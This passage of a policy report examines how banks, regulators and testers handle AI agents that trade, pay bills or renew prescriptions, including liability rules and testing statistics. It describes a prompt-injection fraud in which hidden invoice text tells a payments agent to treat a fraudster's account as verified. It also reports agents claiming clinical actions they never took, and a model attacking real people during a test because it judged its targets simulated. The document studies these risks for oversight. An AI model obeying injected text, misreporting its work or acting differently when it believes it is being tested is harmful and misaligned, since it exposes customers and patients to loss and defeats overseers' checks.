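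The *American Banker* column accepts that the old guidance did not fit but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges the results, because the bank still has a general duty to operate safely. The bank has to guess what answer would satisfy them, and two examiners might want different things. The column also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, that SR 11-7 legally counted as a rule. This point is weaker than the column implies, because the finding concerned a law on reporting rules to Congress, and that law defines "rule" broadly enough to include some non-binding guidance.

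Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, replies that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Banking supervision has always relied on judgement, and no regulation specifies exactly how a bank should manage a difficult borrower. The OCC's framework strengthens this reply because banks can now read what its examiners may consider. But the framework doesn't assure banks that following every suggestion is enough, and it gives examiners no standard to enforce if a bank ignores them all.

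People worried about banks usually make the complaint about missing standards, but customers have reason to make it too. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. These policies matter more when the guidance is optional. An examiner who finds that nobody has tested how to stop the loan-servicing agent may have trouble raising a formal objection until the agent has harmed borrowers.

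Some banks would accept more shared rules. In 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association argued for applying the guidance on models and outside suppliers more broadly across financial services. It compared the possible effect on public trust with that of the law protecting electronic payments. Its members would probably also benefit if nonbank competitors had to meet the same expectations.

A few firm duties would answer much of the complaint without locking in a particular technology, because they would apply however an agent works. Regulators could require every bank to list the agents that can change a customer's account, name a person responsible for each, enforce each agent's permissions in software and regularly test that someone can stop it. They could keep the choice of tests flexible, since testing methods are still the weakest.

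## Letting an agent trade, pay or advise for a customer

An agent that buys shares or pays bills for a customer spends the customer's money, whereas the loan-servicing agent handles the bank's own loans. This raises the further legal question of whether the customer agreed to each transaction. Software has acted without approval for longest in stock markets, where trading algorithms have placed orders by themselves for decades. Regulators write the rules for these algorithms on the assumption that nobody will look at an order before it reaches the exchange.

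### Limits on trading algorithms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Until then, some brokers had let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires any broker with direct access to a market to run automatic checks on each order before sending it. The checks must reject orders that would breach a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

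The EU's equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, covers more stages of an algorithm's use, from testing to live trading. A firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it with preset limits on how many securities it trades and how much it can order. In live trading, the firm must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages the algorithm sends. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include an AI agent that decides when to buy or how much, so an investment firm using one would already have to meet these requirements.

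The market access rule was in force when Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new order-routing software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the change activated an old function that kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. Knight's router made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those malfunction too.

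The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. According to the SEC's order, Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. It also did not check the orders leaving the router against those coming in. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody treated such emails as alerts. A company would repeat Knight's mistake with the $2 million limit if it put an agent's spending limit only in the agent's written instructions.

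### What order limits miss

Order limits catch errors in the size, price and rate of an agent's orders. If a customer asks to sell 100 shares and the agent tries to sell 100,000, the broker's software can reject the order. If the agent gets stuck and repeats the same purchase every second, a cap on messages will stop it. These checks carry over to AI agents much better than banks' model validation methods do.

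The checks in the market access rule don't catch bad advice. If an agent put most of a 70-year-old's savings into a fund that doubles the daily movements of technology shares, a $40,000 order at the market price would pass every check. US law separately requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. To comply, a firm would need a check that uses the customer's age, income and other savings, and it would have to decide what the agent should do if the customer hasn't supplied them.

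Order limits can also miss manipulation that nobody intended. In a simulated market, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs that learn by trial and error can sustain collusive profits without any agreement or communication. Each program learned only that trading less aggressively was more profitable. The programs were far simpler than today's agents, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it would. US law on manipulation generally requires proof of intent or something close to it, which is hard to find in a program. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation focuses more on effects, such as a misleading signal about price, so it would be easier to apply.

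The third gap appears only when many agents act together. Suppose 50,000 customers use agents built on the same foundation model, and one alarming headline leads each agent to sell $4,000 of the same small fund. Each order is far below any broker's limit, but together they total $200 million. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, warns that reliance on the same models could produce this kind of herding and that no individual firm would see it. It recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to monitor patterns across firms. Exchanges can also pause trading after a sharp fall, but by then many customers would already have sold.

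### What US securities regulators have said about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) made agents a new area of focus, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and tasks with so many steps that they are hard to audit.

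The words "actual or intended" are useful because the two can differ. If a customer types "sell my technology shares" and the agent also sells those in her retirement account, it has arguably followed her instruction but sold far more than she meant. An order limit can't detect the difference. The agent could ask before acting on an ambiguous instruction, but customers will soon tire of it if it asks too often.

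FINRA published further observations, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). It points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than normal supervision assumes. But FINRA has not written separate rules for agents. Its position, quoted in Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, is that its existing rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". A broker therefore has to supervise an agent's trades and work out for itself what supervision is adequate.

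The SEC has said less about agents specifically. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to remove certain conflicts of interest from software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. That November, it told firms that its examiners would check whether they had adequate procedures for supervising AI, including in trading. It does not appear to have written any rules for agents since. The withdrawn proposal was very broad, and firms objected that it could have covered ordinary spreadsheets. But these conflicts of interest matter more when software can act, because an agent that earns its maker a commission on certain funds can buy them without persuading anyone.

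### How a payment changes when an agent starts it

An ordinary bank transfer has five steps:

1. The customer gives the bank an amount, a date and the payee's account details.
2. The bank authenticates her, which means checking that the instruction really comes from her.
3. It checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud.
4. It sends the payment through a system such as FedNow in the US or Faster Payments in the UK.
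5. The payee's bank credits the money. On an instant system this takes seconds, and the sender generally can't reverse it.

An agent takes over the first step and, if it logs in with the customer's password, the second as well. If the customer has told it only to "keep my bills paid", the agent chooses the payee, the amount and the date. Card payments protect the customer somewhat better because the card networks have procedures for disputing a charge.

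Suppose the agent renews a $240 insurance policy that the customer meant to drop. She approved the goal but never saw the payment. One view is that she authorised everything the agent did because it is her tool. Another is that she authorised only what she had actually allowed it to do. A strict view would require her to approve each payment, which would leave the agent with little to do. For Mills, the important issue is whether the payment falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". The test is sensible, but payment law in the US, the EU and the UK predates it.

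### The US rule on shared passwords

Regulation E protects US consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If a thief steals her card or password and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50.

However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, password or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. She is fully liable for those transfers, even if the person exceeds the authority she granted, as in the official commentary's example of a family member or co-worker. A customer who gives an agent her password may therefore have to cover every payment it makes, including those she forbade.

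This exception is reasonable for a nephew with a debit card, because the bank can't know what his aunt told him. It is harder to defend for an agent whose limits the bank could read, but the regulation treats both cases the same. The regulation also refers to a "person", which it defines as an individual or an organisation. If a company runs the agent, a court would probably treat the company as the person who received the password, and the customer would bear the loss. If the customer runs open-source software on her own laptop, a court might find that she started the transfer herself, which would also leave her with the loss.

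The customer would be in a stronger position if her bank supplied the agent. According to the commentary, a consumer is not liable for mistaken or fraudulent transfers that a bank's employee initiates. A court could extend this rule to the bank's software, but it isn't clear that one would.

### Consent and strong authentication in the EU and UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. If she denies consenting, the bank has to prove that she did, and a record that somebody used her credentials is not necessarily enough. Consent can cover a series of payments, so this part of the law does not rule out an agent paying on her behalf. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

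Strong customer authentication is a bigger obstacle. When a customer makes an online payment, the bank must normally check two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. An agent can hold her password, but the request to approve €86 for the water company goes to her phone. Some payments are exempt, such as those to payees she has put on a trusted list and some the bank rates as low risk.

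Since 2022, the largest British banks have had to support a type of payment in which the customer approves limits once and a licensed company then makes individual transfers between her own accounts. The payments agent's transfers to savings would fit this well, but paying a plumber's invoice would not. Mills therefore slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the UK's open banking consent model can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks because it needs a person to click "approve".

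The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a new Payment Services Regulation, on which the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Banks don't have to apply it yet, and its transition period will probably last until late 2027 or 2028. Under the agreed terms, banks would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, and would bear losses if they failed to put proper fraud controls in place. Neither change directly addresses an agent's authority.

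### A fraudulent invoice within the agent's limits

Suppose a customer lets her agent pay any household bill of up to $400. A fraudster who knows which company supplies her heating sends a fake invoice by email for $380, with a note that the company has changed its bank account. The amount is close to last winter's bill, so the agent pays it. The agent has followed its rules, and the bank sees only a modest payment that the account can easily cover.

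The fraudster doesn't need a convincing invoice, because he could use prompt injection, hiding text in the file that instructs the agent to treat the new account as verified. A person would probably never notice this text. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that handle money, describes how an attack like this on the language model can later lead to an unauthorised transfer.

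For each place, the table shows who bears the loss in the most likely version of the case. In the US, the agent belongs to an outside company and uses the customer's password. In the EU and UK, the customer has validly consented to the agent's payments.

| Where | How the law probably classifies the payment | Who bears the loss | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Not "unauthorised", because she gave the agent access | The customer | The bank supplied the agent, or she had already told the bank to stop it |
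| EU | Authorised | The customer | The bank can't prove her consent, or failed to check the payee's name |
| UK | Authorised, but induced by fraud | Her bank and the fraudster's bank, half each, except for up to £100 | The banks argue that the fraud deceived only the agent |

The UK result comes from a rule, in force since October 2024, that requires banks to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The customer could recover at least £280 of her £380. But the rule refers to a fraudster deceiving a consumer, and her bank could argue that nobody deceived her because she never saw the invoice. It would be odd for her to lose protection because her agent made the same mistake she would have made, but the wording doesn't rule out the bank's argument.

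Banks can also refuse reimbursement if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. UK and euro-area banks check whether the payee's name matches the account, and a mismatch might have produced a warning in this case. If the agent received that warning and paid anyway, the bank would have to argue that the customer was grossly negligent simply by letting an agent pay her bills. That argument seems weak while banks and regulators are promoting such services.

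Strong authentication could have prevented the loss in both the EU and the UK. The fraudster's account wouldn't be on the customer's list of trusted payees, so she would have to approve the payment on her phone unless the bank applied another exemption. This rule makes agents inconvenient, but it also means a person has to approve the most suspicious payments. She might still approve the payment without checking it, and her approval would then count as evidence of consent.

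According to an industry report described in BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules*, existing payments law is a workable foundation, with gaps that the industry should fill. This is fair for routine payments such as an electricity bill, but less convincing for fraud. The victim of a common fraud could recover most of her money under UK payments law and none under US payments law. In the US, she would have to seek compensation from the company behind the agent, under its contract or general liability law.

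### What a signed mandate proves

Several companies are trying to solve part of this problem with payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a customer has delegated. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the customer signs the exact basket and price if she is present for the purchase. If she won't be present, she signs her intentions in advance, including conditions such as a maximum price. A separate mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

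Her phone stores a private key and uses it to sign the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. If she allowed $400 a bill and the agent tries to pay $900, the bank can reject the payment. This would be clearly better than a shared password, which lets the agent do anything she could do herself.

The mandate doesn't prove that the customer was holding the phone, that she understood what she was signing, or that the agent made a good choice within its limits. In the invoice case, the signature is valid, the amount of 380 is below the limit of 400 and the stated purpose is heating, so the payment passes. A better mandate would list the account number of each company the agent may pay and require a new signature for any change. That would stop this fraud, but the customer would have to sign again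 whenever a company really did change its bank.

Revocation is another weak point, because a mandate still carries a valid signature after the customer cancels it. The bank therefore also has to check an up-to-date list of cancellations.

A mandate could make it harder for the customer to recover the money, because it is good evidence that she authorised the payment, which usually helps the bank in the US and the EU. In the UK it might help her, because the reimbursement rule there covers only authorised payments. Better evidence of delegation therefore needs to come with a decision about who pays when the agent stays within its limits but makes a mistake.

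The technology is also at an early stage. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 as of early 2026. They rate the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, as the most mature protocol they examined. It is mainly for software that buys online services. Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) thought that the industry had enough energy to solve many of the problems, but that no clearly scalable initiative had emerged yet.

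### When a technology company needs permission in Britain

The FCA set out its position for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published in late November 2026. The fullest account is Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Some agents may need FCA authorisation (the regulator's permission to carry on a business) from the day they launch, and others may need it later as they gain new functions. Under the law, the need for authorisation depends on what a company's product does, even if the company is called a technology provider.

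The table applies the general UK rules to some possible functions. The classifications are approximate and are not FCA decisions.

| What the agent does for the customer | Likely position of the company that provides it |
|---|---|
| Explains how a type of savings account works | Usually needs no permission |
| Starts payments from her bank account | Provides a payment service and needs permission |
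| Finds a lender and arranges the loan | Acts as a credit broker and needs permission |
| Tells her which fund to buy, given her age and income | Gives investment advice and needs permission |
| Buys and sells her investments at its own discretion | Manages investments and needs permission |

One conversation with a general-purpose chatbot could fall under several of these rows. The chatbot might explain pensions in general, be told that the user is 58 and has £90,000 saved, and then name a fund. The FCA acknowledges that such cases are complex, particularly when a language model uses personal context. It expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information and to back them with safeguards in the product. If the chatbot also offered to buy the fund, a disclaimer alone would be a poor substitute for regulation.

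The rules also leave a gap for software that nobody provides as a business. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that Mao and colleagues describe, lets people deploy an agent that controls its own digital wallet. If a customer installs such software herself, the FCA may have no company to authorise. Mills suggests that influence over customers may increasingly come from outside the FCA's remit. His review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. The FCA planned to examine the boundaries of its remit within three to six months of the Mills review's publication in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Parliament and the Treasury would have to make any change to the remit.

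The main obligation on regulated firms is the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Fraud by changed bank details is common enough to be foreseeable, so a firm would find it hard to justify letting the payments agent pay a new account without an extra check. The firm should also show the customer what the agent may do and give her someone to contact when a payment goes wrong. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent.

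The duty becomes harder to meet as agents do more. Mills notes that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that acts continuously, and that customers may not understand a service that makes thousands of small decisions. A firm could send a monthly summary and ask the customer to renew the agent's authority every few months. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits.

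Financial rules are not the only ones that apply to these agents. The FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November, the four regulators sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of companies launching these products (DRCF (2026)). The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data within a streaming service. This could concern all four regulators, and the company would need to know which to call first.

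### Identity, delegated authority and banks that refuse agents

The UK has no register of agents or their operators. Mills writes that when an agent asks for a payment, the bank cannot tell it from an impersonator. In October 2026 the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Mills had earlier recommended that the FCA define minimum conditions for agents acting for consumers, including an identity linked to the customer and a mandate with a verifiable scope, limits and means of cancellation.

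Mills prefers to build these standards into open finance, the UK's project for letting customers share data from savings, insurance and other financial products. That approach would cover far more than payments and could spare small firms from supporting a different standard for each platform. The review says that agents may spread faster than open finance matures. In that case, the card networks and large technology companies would set the standards first, and their rules would determine who bears the losses.

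Until there is a framework, the FCA asks firms to work out how they would recognise an agent, check its permissions and help a customer when something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, given the liabilities. Mills predicts that a firm unsure who will pay for an outside agent's mistake will require its own customer to confirm each step. The large US firms that barred outside agents in October went further. Their bans were reasonable on safety grounds while many agents were logging in with customers' passwords.

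The refusals also benefit the banks commercially, because customers who can't use an outside agent have one less way to move their savings to a bank that pays more interest. British and EU banks have less freedom to refuse, because they must give licensed payment companies access to customers' accounts unless they have objective reasons to suspect fraud or unauthorised access. They can block an unlicensed agent that logs in with a customer's password, but they can't block all outside agents as a matter of policy. US banks have no equivalent duty to let outsiders start payments.

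A bank could give a customer's agent access gradually, starting with transfers between her own accounts. A fraudster who sends the agent a false invoice would then gain nothing, and the worst likely error is an overdraft fee, which the bank can refund. Next, the bank could allow payments to companies she has already paid, with fixed account numbers and a monthly cap. She would still have to approve any new payee.

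## Working out how much testing is enough

A bank that widens an agent's access in stages has to decide how many correct payments justify the next stage. Robotaxi companies face the same decision about miles driven, and Utah chose 250 prescription renewals for each class of drugs. A simple formula gives the minimum number of trials. A company can reach that minimum in weeks when it is testing for common errors, but a fleet needs years when it is testing for deaths, because they are much rarer.

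### The zero-failure bound

If an agent makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it completes n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5%, a tester who sees no serious errors in n cases can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

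The renewal agent's company therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a serious prescribing error to show that the agent makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months in Utah. At that pace, reaching 3,000 would take almost four years.

A single serious error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 cases. An agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000 to have an 80% chance of making none. A company should therefore plan for more cases and decide in advance how many errors it will accept. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The formula also works only if reviewers notice every serious error. If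 they notice only half, the company needs 6,000 clean cases.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driving. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

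### Changed software, repeated cases and rare conditions

The formula holds only if every trial tests the same agent. If a company collects 2,000 clean cases, updates the model and collects 1,000 more, it has shown a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the update made nothing worse. Based on its own 1,000 cases alone, the new version could still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 renewals came from 300 patients who each renewed ten times. If the agent overlooks a patient's kidney disease at one renewal, it will probably overlook it at the others. The test may then contain little more information than 300 cases, which supports a bound of only 1%. Simulated runs are especially prone to this problem because 10,000 versions of one street all share the simulator's errors.

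Rare conditions are a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 1 patient in 200 takes another drug that interacts dangerously, 3,000 ordinary renewals will include about 15 such patients. Even if the agent handles all 15 correctly, its error rate in that group could be as high as 18%. To lower the group's bound to 1 in 1,000, the company would have to wait for 600,000 ordinary renewals or seek out 3,000 such patients.

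### Waymo's 271 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its safety with that of human drivers, at least on injuries. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

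The result depends heavily on how Waymo built the human benchmark. It started with police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then raised the human injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average. Comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would have made Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate. Waymo's count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

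Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these results. Its totals imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, and a standard Poisson calculation puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, the totals imply 3 crashes against 58, and the small number of crashes widens the range to between 85% and 99%. These intervals cover only chance variation, not uncertainty about unreported human crashes, which is harder to quantify. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

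The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but not that the cars meet the UN standard of a "competent and careful" driver.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the system doesn't change. Waymo's total combines miles driven on many software releases. A fatal crash also counts even if the robotaxi contributed little or nothing to it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's results are for city streets without snow.

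### What independent analysts found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 68% for those crashes and 81% for injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

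One objection is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This affects claims about crash severity more than it affects Waymo's overall result, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

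Insurance claims are another check because they depend partly on who was liable. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers in the same areas. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

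These results suggest that Waymo's cars do less damage partly because they rarely cause crashes. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of the remaining total. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking, which could also produce this pattern by causing other drivers to hit the driverless cars.

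Waymo's record is strong evidence about Waymo's cars on the streets where they already drive. Another company could not use it to support a safety case for its own software.

### How errors compound over a task

A crash rate per mile covers everything the car does in that mile. Tests of software agents often measure single steps instead, which can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the loan-servicing agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it would complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and 20 steps about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 95% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, it would have to get 99.74% of steps right.

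This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose the renewal agent opens the wrong patient's record, notices that the date of birth doesn't match and searches again. If it catches and repairs 80% of its errors like this, only 0.2% of steps end in a lasting error, and it completes about 96% of 20-step tasks. But the agent can only recover from errors it can notice and reverse. If it notices a wrong account number just after sending an instant payment, it is too late to correct the mistake. Testers should therefore count every wrong payment as a failure, but can reasonably overlook a search that the agent corrected.

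Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also underestimates how often an agent completes whole tasks if errors cluster in a few hard ones. The only reliable way to measure that rate is to run the tasks from start to finish.

### Agents tested on completed actions

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each agent worked in a test health record, where it could look up results, order scans and prescribe drugs. Scripts checked whether the right orders were in the record, and a language model graded much of the reasoning and documentation. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed the task in 46% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 32%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in 19%.

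GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three of its runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have completed about 10% all three times, so the model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Three successful runs of one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one successful run of each of three different tasks.

The agents rarely reached wrong conclusions. They more often omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also wrote the correct prescription in the patient's notes without placing the order. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which covers 10 models and 12,000 simulated patient conversations, similarly found that the weakest agents reported clinical actions they had never carried out. The best agents completed nearly all their tasks, but they still misjudged how urgently some patients needed care and sometimes confirmed results they had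 not checked. Anyone testing the renewal agent should check that the prescription reached the pharmacy rather than rely on the agent's summary.

An average score can also hide excessive caution. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026), half of the tasks required no action. GPT-5.5 passed 93% of those but only 77% of the tasks that required action. An agent that never did anything would have scored 50% overall. A company should report wrong renewals and wrong refusals separately because they harm patients in different ways.

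*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57% of 75 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 51%. The difference is five tasks, and each agent had only one attempt per task, so it could easily be luck. Most of the tasks involve interpreting scans or analysing records, so the scores are only indirect evidence about an agent that prescribes.

Public tests of financial agents often grade the answer to a research question, such as a figure from a company's accounts, rather than a completed transaction. One exception is τ-Banking, a 2026 test in which an agent handles customer support for an invented bank. The agent must search about 700 documents and change simulated accounts. Models from around the start of 2026, such as GPT-5.2, completed at most about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. Newer models probably do better, but a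 bank would still need to test the payments agent on its own systems, because its fee rules and account types won't match the invented bank's.

### Real users behave differently

Benchmarks usually give an agent clear and complete information, which patients often don't provide. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain tried to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the language models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people without them. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures well.

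The trial used old models, including GPT-4o, that only gave advice. But a newer renewal agent still depends on the patient to mention the fainting. The FDA's proposed competency tests would partly address this by requiring confirmation in clinical settings.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

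A model that believes it is being tested may behave well for the examiner, or behave badly because it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took actions against real people outside the test. It went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

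In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The investigators recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a deployed agent could mistake a real patient whose answers seem odd for a simulated one.

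Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Developers can look for signs of recognition by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and in ordinary use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial. A similar rate is only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

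### Simulation, shadow running and staged release

Companies can respond to these limits in three main ways, and each covers a weakness of the others.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the agent handles thousands of rare or dangerous situations | Errors in the simulator, and behaviour that changes because the agent recognises it |
| Shadow running, in which the agent sees live cases but its actions have no effect | Whether its decisions suit real, untidy cases | How people or traffic would have responded to its actions |
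| Staged release | What happens when it really acts | Rare harms and slow ones, until many people have been exposed |

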